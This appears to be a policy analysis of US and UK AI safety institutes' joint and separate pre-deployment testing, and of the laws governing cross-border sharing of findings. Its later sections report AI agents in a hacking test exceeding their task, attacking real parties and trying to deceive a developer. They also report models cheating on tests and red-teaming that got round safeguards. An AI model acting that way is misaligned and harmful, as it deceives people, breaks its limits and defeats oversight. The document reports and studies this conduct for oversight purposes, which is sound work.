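Scores in the two tables aren't comparable. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the American machine-learning test in the first report and 49% in the second, after US AISI changed the conditions. It doubled the number of attempts from five to ten, raised the limit on the model's messages from 60 to 100 and capped how long its tools could run. The second average also covers eight tasks, although the text mentions nine, but dropping the ninth doesn't explain the fall. Under the same conditions, Sonnet's 49% was almost level with o1's 48%, so comparing o1 with Sonnet's earlier 57% would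 exaggerate Sonnet's lead.

US AISI's biology results for o1 resembled those for Sonnet, with o1 weaker than the experts in most areas and about level with them at reading tables. US AISI also rewrote some multiple-choice questions so that models had to produce their own answers. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had answered some questions correctly by ruling out the wrong options. Some of the drop was less meaningful, because many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379.

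#### Why the hacking results disagreed

In the American institute's hacking test, o1 outscored the next-best model by ten percentage points, but in the British institute's test it did no better than the upgraded Sonnet, and it did worse at the easier level.

The mix of challenges explains much of the difference between o1's results in the American and British tests. Of the 40 American challenges, 15 were about cryptography, which often means finding a mathematical flaw in a code. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more, all about cryptography. Without those three, it would have solved 15 challenges, one more than the next best models. UK AISI organised its challenges around other skills, such as finding weaknesses in software and moving through a network, so a model that had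 mainly become better at mathematical puzzles had less chance to show it.

Chance may also have contributed to the gap, since the American score has a standard error of eight percentage points and a different choice of challenges could easily have narrowed it. OpenAI's own results were closer to the British ones. OpenAI tested a near-final o1 on more than a hundred hacking challenges and found it no better than o1-preview. On the professional-level challenges, o1-preview solved 16% while o1 solved 13%. OpenAI attributed this difference largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

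Most likely, o1 had improved at cryptography problems but not much at hacking in general. A government that saw only the American score might have feared a broad jump in ability, and one that saw only the British scores might have missed the improvement.

#### The 36% and 46% scores

UK AISI's apprentice-level score for o1 appears as both 36% and 46%. The summary page gives 36% for o1 and 46% for the best comparison model. The technical report's opening list of findings gives 46% for both o1 and the upgraded Sonnet, but its detailed results give 36% for o1 and 46% for the upgraded Sonnet.

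The lower figure, 36%, is more likely to be right, because it appears in both the detailed results and the summary page. The 46% in the opening list looks like Sonnet's score copied into the wrong place. But 36% doesn't match the report's count of 13 challenges at this level, since solving five would be 38% and solving four would be 31%. The figure may be based on an old total, because the Sonnet test had 14 apprentice-level challenges and five out of 14 is 36%. It may instead have been copied from o1's score on challenges that involved finding weaknesses in software, which was also 36%.

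The error matters little in practice, because the two models probably differed by a single challenge, and UK AISI concluded that o1 was within the margin of error of the best comparison models. But it's a reason not to rely too heavily on individual figures from work done this quickly. The scores are also only of historical interest now. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field where it said performance was already improving rapidly.

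### How the o1 test differed

The institutes tested Sonnet's safeguards but not o1's. They gave no reason for this, but the version of o1 they received lacked some protections that OpenAI planned to include in the public model. They would have learned little about the finished safeguards by testing an incomplete set. The absence of those protections may have helped the other tests, since a model with fewer protections may refuse fewer tasks.

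The early version of o1 also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. An agent can't do anything if the testers' software can't read its commands. US AISI and UK AISI rewrote their instructions and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they still warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

One British test suggests that some weakness remained. It gave models tools that sometimes had bugs and checked whether they noticed. The early o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 72% for the upgraded Sonnet and 73% for o1-preview. Such a large gap between o1 and its own preview version would be odd unless something was wrong with the version tested or the set-up. But this test alone doesn't explain o1's poor average in software engineering, which would rise only from 50% to 54% without it, still well behind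 Sonnet's.

More people saw the o1 material than the Sonnet material. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The NSA and CISA experts read transcripts of o1 at work and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might do in practice. The Sonnet report mentions no such help from other American agencies. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had suggested new wording for some items in UK AISI's private set of requests for help with crime and had proposed others.

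The experts may have come through the TRAINS taskforce, to which these agencies belonged. NIST had announced the taskforce on 20 November, the day after the Sonnet report came out, but the o1 report doesn't mention it.

The transcripts that the NSA and CISA experts read were from the public American challenges. Their review therefore showed intelligence and security officials how OpenAI's model behaved, but it didn't require any British secrets.

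### What the second institute added

Involving a second institute mainly widened the range of tests. UK AISI contributed private hacking challenges, reasoning tasks and, for Sonnet, a close look at how the model performed with human help. US AISI contributed the published biology results and the cryptography challenges, on which o1 improved most clearly.

Outside the safeguard tests, the institutes could not easily check each other's work because they rarely measured the same thing in the same way. Their hacking results for o1 disagreed, and without a common set of challenges they could not tell how much of the gap came from the choice of tasks and how much from the set-up of the agents. Running a few of the same challenges would have helped, and using public ones would have exposed no secrets.

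Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for UK AISI's tests but later objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. Their objection is reasonable, because a company can't easily act on two sets of scores it can't compare. But full standardisation would have a drawback too. If both institutes had used only the American hacking challenges, they might well have concluded that o1 was better at hacking in general.

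Public documents don't show what the second institute, UK AISI, added to the testing on biology, the most dangerous subject. It may have found something that changed how US AISI saw its own results, or nothing of interest.

### What short access cost

After running its full set of hacking tests on Sonnet, UK AISI found and corrected severe faults in them, including a tool that kept timing out. In its software tests, it ran some tasks fewer times than planned and may have counted some technical failures as failures by the model. It believed it had dealt with most of these problems, but warned that the rest might bias the results.

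The institutes also had little time to find out what the models could do at their best. UK AISI tried only one basic design of hacking agent and didn't tailor it to particular challenges. It had no time to repeat on o1 the detailed work with human helpers that it had done on Sonnet, and it stated that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Testers had seen an earlier model, o1-preview, warn users when a hacking technique might set off an alarm and advise them how to avoid it, and UK AISI had to infer from this that o1 could probably do the same.

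METR's tests of another early version of o1, which OpenAI included in the system card, show how much difference more work on the set-up could make. With a simple set-up, o1 seemed worse than the best public model. After METR adapted the set-up, o1 did better than that model had with the simple set-up, and about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly.

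Short access therefore makes a model's failures harder to interpret than its successes. If a model breaks into a practice system during a hurried test, it has clearly shown that it can. If it fails, the testers may not have found the right set-up, and users with months to experiment may find it later. A government that receives results like these from an ally can act on the successes, but it should be much more careful about taking reassurance from the failures.

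## Testing by both governments since 2025

The o1 report of December 2024 appears to be the last that the two institutes published together on an unreleased model. The AI Security Institute's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, has only one later item written with its American counterpart, an assessment of Kimi K3, which had already been released. Both institutes kept testing American models before release, but they mostly reported separately, and much of the work shifted from measuring capabilities to finding weaknesses in safeguards.

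Other publications replaced the joint reports. UK AISI published its own findings on named models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and in December 2025 it pooled two years of results in a report on trends. CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found still lagged behind the leading American models. The developers published the fullest accounts of the work on safeguards.

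### OpenAI's account

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with both institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and that UK AISI tried to get round the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and the GPT-5 model from helping people misuse biology.

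Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff understand the system, and they tested it again after release. They found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker bypass the product's protections in some circumstances. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. CAISI's staff had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and changed their minds only after further analysis. A summary sent to UK AISI before that analysis would have been falsely reassuring.

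UK AISI's work began in May and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content
- test set-ups with particular protections switched off.

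OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts, so testers could continue after attempts that might have got an ordinary user banned. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would test a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would test it again. OpenAI assessed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute and decided how to respond to each. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of its filters.

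According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of testing. By then, finding a broadly effective way round them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account. This is encouraging, but OpenAI published no measurements to support it, whereas the 2024 reports gave scores and methods that outsiders could criticise.

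OpenAI concluded that continuing work can yield more than one-off tests before a release. It has an interest in that conclusion, because continuing work produces private reports of flaws and no public assessment of a model. Still, it is probably right that continuing work finds more flaws, since short access badly limited the 2024 tests.

The institutes' work also overlapped more than OpenAI's two examples suggest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, reports in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that both institutes tested GPT-5's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that both tested its safeguards. The longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks. At least one tester could use a version without safeguards, but the nonprofit doesn't specify which tester, so the two institutes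 may not have had equal access.

### Anthropic's account

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company had both institutes test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get round a model's protections. Each institute tested several versions before release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, under what Anthropic called "our respective agreements".

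Anthropic supplied much the same kinds of material as OpenAI had given UK AISI. Government testers received prototypes and a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. They also received details of how the safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities, the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits, and direct access to the filters' scores. During critical phases, the testers and Anthropic were in touch every day.

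The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of them, because fixing that flaw alone would have left others of the same type.

Anthropic credits these discoveries to "government red-teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and doesn't specify which institute found what. Readers therefore can't tell whether CAISI and UK AISI received identical material, or whether either found something the other had missed. That comparison would be valuable because if two teams working separately find the same weakness, criminals may well find it too.

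The governments could also have learned of each other's findings through Anthropic's record of known vulnerabilities. If the record included flaws that UK AISI had reported, CAISI could have learned of them from Anthropic without UK AISI sending anything, and vice versa. Anthropic would then have decided what each government learned about the other's work. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whose findings the record contained.

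### How deeper access changes the sharing problem

Sharing a report on a safeguard's weak points is much riskier for an institute than sharing a score. OpenAI acknowledged that UK AISI's inside knowledge had helped the institute find failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. A leak of its reports could therefore give attackers better information than they could gather themselves.

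The risk is greatest before the developer fixes the flaw, when another government also has the most reason to want a warning. CAISI would have gained little by warning UK AISI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI fixed them quickly. UK AISI worked on biological safeguards for months and probably often knew of weaknesses that OpenAI had not yet fixed. A fixed flaw can still be sensitive, because other companies' filters may have the same weakness.

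Consent is harder to define as well. In 2024 each test ended with a set of findings, which the developer could read before deciding whether the institute could share them abroad. When an institute and a developer meet weekly, what the institute learns is scattered across messages, notes and staff members' memories. A developer that agrees to let the institute share "findings" may not know how much that covers.

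Parallel access could avoid some of these difficulties, but testing at this depth takes a lot of work from the developer. OpenAI did special engineering work for UK AISI and built custom test set-ups in response to its results. It might do that for two governments but is unlikely to for ten. The others would have to rely more on onward sharing, and the information they wanted would be the kind most dangerous to pass on.

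Dividing the work also leaves gaps in what each government knows. CAISI learned things about an agent's security that UK AISI may not know, and UK AISI spent months on biological safeguards that protect Americans too. Unless the institutes exchange findings, each saves effort but knows less about the other's subject than if it had done the work itself.

Outside researchers were worried about giving evaluators access even before anyone passed information on. In May 2026 RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published a study of this access. Louise Marie Hurel, one of its three authors, warned that the security risks were "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The risks include leaks of company secrets and exploitation by hackers working for states.

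### Evidence that the institutes told each other

Officials on both sides have said that they worked together, but not that they exchanged findings. The most direct statement came from NIST, which on 25 September 2025 described CAISI's research and evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". That could mean that the institutes exchanged detailed reports, or only that they worked with the same companies and compared methods. OpenAI's account fits the second reading better, because it credits the ChatGPT Agent findings to CAISI alone and the biological findings to UK AISI alone.

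The day after the companies' accounts, UK AISI published a short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute praised its "successful collaboration with CAISI" but credited the two developers with providing the non-public tools and safeguard details. It seems to have got this information directly from them rather than through the American government.

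The Kimi K3 assessment is stronger evidence, although testing the Chinese model involved no confidential access. One of the tests was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. According to NIST, the closed American models ran with safeguards disabled, which the public versions don't allow. Both institutes put their names to the results, so both had presumably seen at least the scores from these non-public set-ups.

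These were only scores, though, and the American models already had public versions. The assessment does show that the institutes could work together quickly, since they published it a week after Kimi K3's release. There is no comparable public evidence that either institute sent the other the vulnerability reports from 2025.

### The Mythos tests and CAISI's count

UK AISI's best-known tests in 2026 were of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos models. It published its results on the first, Mythos Preview, in April. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In the joint tests of 2024, no model had solved even half of the challenges at the much easier apprentice level.

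Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected company.

A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

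These repeated tests suggest that UK AISI had continuing access to Anthropic's models. It also tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review, according to Ticong. In September, Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

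The American record is harder to judge. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, but it gave no results and didn't break the total down by model or subject. The total can't be compared directly with the 30-odd systems that UK AISI had tested by the end of 2025, because an institute may evaluate one system several times. American officials can read UK AISI's findings on Mythos Preview on its website, but British officials learn from CAISI's count only that tests took place, unless the center tells them more in private.

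### The unauthorised actions of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute discovered that AI agents in a hacking test had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), UK AISI had been comparing a new practice network with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs.

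| Model | Test runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine runs for Mythos 5 and the figures for the other five models follow from the totals UK AISI published. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material it had left online, so the nine runs don't mean that Mythos 5 would misbehave in about a fifth of similar tests.

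In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a software developer into accepting harmful code. The developer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. It couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

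UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it could do as a "trusted testing partner". Some tasks had faulty instructions that led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

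UK AISI accepted much of the blame. The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. UK AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. It also had some warning, because on 21 July it had published a finding that models cheated in all its tests of hacking ability. Once it discovered the problem, it stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

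#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models that summer, but UK AISI's incident was probably not the main reason. On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those happened in tests run with a different evaluator, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the UK AISI incident separately and dates the pause only to "after the incidents".

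Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) linked the pause to the three July incidents. Reuters also treated the British case as separate. It reported that the pause had lasted several weeks and that outside testing had resumed by 31 August. The pause is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had lost confidence in UK AISI in particular.

### What the incident did to trust

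After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept new conditions. Tests should normally run in a sealed environment without internet access, and testers should check that environment before each evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model exactly what it may do, and monitor it in real time so they can stop a run that goes wrong. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will work out whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that exceeds its task.

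UK AISI had previously made that last decision itself. The new conditions give a private company some say in how a government laboratory runs its tests. This is reasonable when the company's model could harm outsiders, but it makes sharing access with other governments' institutes harder. If UK AISI wanted to let another institute use an Anthropic model with reduced safeguards, Anthropic would presumably expect that institute to meet the same conditions, which a small one might struggle to do.

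UK AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could not resume most of this work until around the start of October. So for about two months, it could not have run these tests on a new model even if a developer had offered one.

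The working relationships appear to have survived. UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and continued investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic later said it planned to analyse the records of the British test runs itself. The incident did not noticeably discourage UK AISI from publishing unfavourable findings. In late September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

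The Trump administration's reported request to developers explains Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 at least as well as the incident does, although the decision came only weeks later. Developers may also have drawn opposite lessons from the incident, because UK AISI had taken a risk that it should have recognised but had also discovered dangerous behaviour in their models and told them about it.

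It isn't publicly known whether UK AISI warned CAISI before 4 August. Its report mentioned contacting GitHub, the software platform involved, and other affected parties, and working with the two developers, but didn't mention CAISI. CAISI also tests models with reduced safeguards, so it could have used a private warning in the week before publication. Relations between the institutes had not broken down. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named CAISI, under its new name, among the technical authorities with which UK AISI had worked.

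## Legal limits on passing developer information abroad

Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have a law specifically about AI institutes warning their foreign counterparts. General laws on company secrets, public records, exports and official secrecy apply instead. Most of these laws limit what officials may do without the developer's permission, so the developer can remove the obstacle by consenting. Export controls and classification rules require the government's permission, even if the developer consents.

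### The Trade Secrets Act

The main American restriction is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), a criminal law that applies to officers and employees of the US government, including CAISI's staff. It prohibits them from disclosing, "to any extent not authorized by law", certain company information that they learned through their work. The Act covers trade secrets and information about a company's processes, operations or style of work. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

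The Act has no exception for allied governments, so telling a British official is as much a disclosure as telling a journalist. It also covers what officials learn from "any examination or investigation" by their agency. A CAISI test could well count as an examination, in which case the Act may cover CAISI's own results as well as documents from the developer. A description of how a safeguard works almost certainly relates to a company's processes or operations, but it's arguable whether a bare score does.

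The U.S. Supreme Court considered what "authorized by law" means in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). A defence agency planned to release reports on the workforce at Chrysler's plants, and the government argued that Labor Department rules allowed it. The court held that an agency's rule can authorise disclosure only if it has the force of law. To have that force, the rule must affect people's rights and obligations, Congress must have given the agency power to make it, and the agency must have followed the required procedures. The Labor Department's rules failed this test because Congress had not been thinking of company secrets when it passed the laws behind them, and because the department had not given the public a chance to comment.

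By this standard, the memorandum the American and British governments signed in April 2024 probably doesn't authorise disclosure, since it is neither a statute nor a regulation. An executive order might not be enough either. The rules in *Chrysler* carried out a presidential order on equal employment, and the court still looked for a grant of power from Congress. NIST's governing statute allows it to cooperate with other governments on standards, but that general permission is a weak basis for disclosing a company's secrets.

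According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, to convict an employee for a disclosure the government must prove that the employee knew official policy, a regulation or the law forbade it. Someone at CAISI who followed written instructions would therefore be hard to convict.

The agency could still have acted unlawfully. In *Chrysler* the court decided that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. That right is useful only to a company that knows about the decision. Chrysler was able to go to court on the day the agency was due to release the documents because the agency had told it about the release five days earlier. A developer might never learn that CAISI had emailed its information to UK AISI.

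The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has an express rule for this problem. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), the FDA must treat foreign officials like any member of the public, apart from listed exceptions. One exception allows it to give a foreign regulator confidential commercial information if the regulator promises in writing to protect it and either the company consents or the FDA finds that sharing would serve public health. The FDA's *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (2000) extended the rule to some international organisations, though the FDA expected to share with them almost only when the company consented. A staff manual refers FDA employees to agency-wide procedures for exchanging non-public information with foreign counterparts. CAISI has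 no comparable public rule, so it must rely much more on each developer's consent.

### Research agreements with federal laboratories

A stricter ban applies if a developer's agreement with CAISI is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner. Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, this ban has no exception for disclosures that another law authorises.

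The laboratory's director may separately protect the laboratory's own results for up to five years, and exempt them from public records requests, if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. In rare cases, such as nuclear technology, the protection can last up to 30 years. This protection is optional, so a CRADA doesn't automatically stop CAISI from sharing a score.

It's unclear whether the developers' agreements are CRADAs. NIST called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, and Axios reported that a government spokesperson used the same term for the updated versions. NIST's announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI uses only the word "agreements". CAISI does use the term CRADA elsewhere. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a research agreement with a nonprofit that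 develops ways to test AI systems while keeping the models or test questions confidential.

This difference in labels suggests, but doesn't prove, that the developers' agreements aren't CRADAs. The statute's definition covers any agreement in which a laboratory contributes staff, facilities or other resources, but no money, and its partner contributes resources to specified research. The developers' agreements seem to fit, since CAISI contributes testers and the developer contributes a model. But NIST can also accept secret material under other laws. Its *Data Transfer Agreement* for a programme that assesses AI systems, for example, relies on different statutes to receive proprietary software and data.

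NIST's model CRADA, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), bars the laboratory from giving a company's proprietary information to any other "entity" without the company's written consent, unless the law requires disclosure. That would include a foreign government and probably another American agency. The contract also bars people who don't work for NIST from its project team, so an agreement that lets testers from across the US government take part must use different terms.

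The model contract is less strict about results. Data that NIST first produces during the project is a separate category, which both sides may use for their own purposes, subject to their other obligations. Each side gets 30 days to review anything the other plans to disclose publicly, but this might not apply to a private message to UK AISI. The contract still protects any company secret that a result reveals, possibly including the AI model's existence. NIST must also promptly tell the company about requests for the company's proprietary information. On a plain reading, this covers a request from UK AISI but not a warning that CAISI sends unprompted.

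### American public records requests

Anyone can request records from a US agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act has nine exemptions, and the fourth matters most to developers. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that this exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company.

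The current test of what is confidential under the U.S. Freedom of Information Act comes from the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop earned from food stamps. Lower courts had ordered disclosure because it was unlikely to cause the shops "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court rejected that test because it found no basis for it in the Act. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

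An unreleased model's design easily meets this standard if CAISI has promised secrecy. A score CAISI produced itself is harder to protect. According to older guidance from the Justice Department's Office of Information Policy, the fourth exemption can't cover information generated within an agency. Courts have nevertheless let agencies withhold parts of their own documents that would reveal what a company supplied. CAISI could make that case more easily for a detailed report than for a single score. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from disclosure before using most exemptions.

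The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler*. Most of the duty to withhold comes from the Trade Secrets Act. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington held that this Act covers at least everything in the fourth exemption. If no exemption applies, the agency must release the record to anyone who requests it, and the Freedom of Information Act itself authorises the disclosure. CAISI could therefore almost certainly share the same information with UK AISI lawfully.

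### Export controls

Sending technical information abroad may require a licence even if the developer consents. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with possible military uses, and separate State Department rules cover defence technology. The Commerce rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, among other activities. A test score would rarely qualify, because nobody can build a model from it. A safeguard's source code or a detailed account of how a company trained its model might qualify, depending on what is on the control list at the time.

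Export rules can apply even when information stays in the United States. If CAISI shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national at its office in Maryland, the rules treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, known as a "deemed export". A conversation or a look at a screen can count if it reveals the technology. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States, but it could apply to a British researcher on one of the staff exchanges that the US and British governments discussed in 2024.

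US export rules for AI models have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the control list, and in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind that rule. Under older guidance on cloud computing, remote use of software counted as a service, not an export, so giving a foreign institute remote access to a model would be easier than sending it a copy. But the government can impose special restrictions by order, as it did in June 2026.

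Some test records could fall under export controls for reasons unrelated to AI. The control list includes technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens, so a transcript in which a model gives detailed and correct instructions for doing so could need a licence. The list also includes hacking technology, with exclusions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. A licence exception covers some transfers to cooperating governments, including Britain's. Export law is therefore unlikely to block an ordinary warning to Britain, though CAISI would have to check the full transcripts before sending them.

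### Classification

Classified information moves through separate channels that only people with security clearance can use. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, an authorised official may classify information if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons of mass destruction or scientific matters relating to national security, and the government must own it, control it or have commissioned it.

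CAISI's finding about a model can be classified because the government produced it, but the developer's own test of the same model generally can't be, even if it gives the same result. The developer could therefore still tell UK AISI what its own staff had found, subject to export controls, but it could not repeat what CAISI had told it in a classified briefing.

British officials need suitable clearance and equipment, as well as American approval, to receive a classified American finding. Britain and the United States have exchanged classified material for decades, so channels already exist. A finding may reach a British intelligence or defence body before it reaches UK AISI, because those bodies already handle American secrets.

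### The British duty of confidence

In Britain a developer's main protection is the duty of confidence, which comes from case law. The usual test for a breach comes from *Coco v A N Clark* (1969). The information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret, and someone must have used or disclosed it without permission. The judge left open whether the owner must also suffer harm. A developer can sue for damages or ask a court to stop the disclosure.

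A duty of confidence can exist without a contract, and it can bind someone who receives information second-hand and knows that it is confidential. If CAISI gives UK AISI a developer's secret, UK AISI may owe the developer this duty even without an agreement between them. Telling another government could breach the duty just as publishing the secret would. In *Ingenious Media* (2016), a case about what a tax official had told journalists, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a public body that receives confidential information for one purpose generally may not use it for another.

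English law allows disclosure of confidential information when the public interest is strong enough, and the choice of recipient matters. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist sent a confidential report on a dangerous patient to the hospital and the Home Office. The Court of Appeal held that this was justified, though selling the story to a newspaper would not have been. UK AISI could make a similar argument for sending an allied institute a narrow warning about a serious danger. Sending the whole design of a safeguard would be much harder to justify. The American Trade Secrets Act has no such balancing test, so UK AISI has more room than CAISI to act in an emergency without the developer's consent.

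### Public records requests in Britain

UK AISI is part of a government department, so the public can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Four exemptions are most likely to apply.

| Section | What officials may withhold | Must they weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Information that they need to keep secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Information that would be likely to harm relations with another state or British interests abroad, and confidential information from another state | Yes |
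| 41 | Information from someone else, if publishing it would be a breach of confidence that a person could sue over | Not separately, but the law of confidence includes a public interest defence |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information that would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

Section 27 is especially useful for protecting American findings because officials can withhold confidential information from another state without showing that its release would harm relations with that state. Information counts as confidential if the other state supplied it on terms that require secrecy, or in circumstances where it would reasonably expect secrecy. CAISI should therefore state its confidentiality terms when it sends a finding.

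Section 41 covers only information an institute obtained from someone else so, like the American fourth exemption, it fits a developer's documents better than UK AISI's own scores. For those scores, UK AISI would more likely rely on section 43 or, for a dangerous capability, section 24. Under section 24, a minister can certify that national security requires secrecy, and the certificate is conclusive unless someone successfully appeals against it. These sections can also let officials refuse to confirm whether they hold the information, which matters when a model's existence is secret.

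These sections govern requests from the public. They neither permit nor forbid a private transfer to another government.

### The Official Secrets Act

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 can make an unauthorised transfer a crime. Section 3 applies to government employees and contractors who make a damaging disclosure of information about international relations, or of confidential information from another state. "Damaging" includes endangering British interests abroad. If the information came from another state, its confidentiality can be enough to show that disclosure would probably do such harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

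An employee acting in accordance with their official duty has a defence of lawful authority, so Section 3 restrains individual staff more than it restrains the government. A researcher at UK AISI who privately emailed a CAISI finding to a friend in Canada's institute might commit an offence. The same transfer probably would not be an offence if ministers approved it, even if CAISI objected. The US would then have grounds for a diplomatic complaint, and perhaps a reason to stop sharing information.

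Section 6 covers information that Britain has given another state in confidence. Suppose UK AISI sends Canada a security warning, an official there leaks it, and it reaches a journalist in London. The journalist commits an offence if they disclose it, the disclosure is damaging, and they knew or had good reason to believe both that it was leaked British information and that disclosing it would be damaging. The British Act generally would not apply to a Canadian official who leaks the warning in Ottawa, so Britain has to rely on Canadian law and Canada's promises.

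### UK AISI's lack of statutory powers

UK AISI has no statutory power to pass a developer's information abroad or to demand it in the first place. Parliament didn't create the institute, which works under the ordinary powers of the minister responsible for it. A minister can use these powers to sign agreements, invite companies to cooperate and talk to other governments without a special Act, but not to override a duty of confidence.

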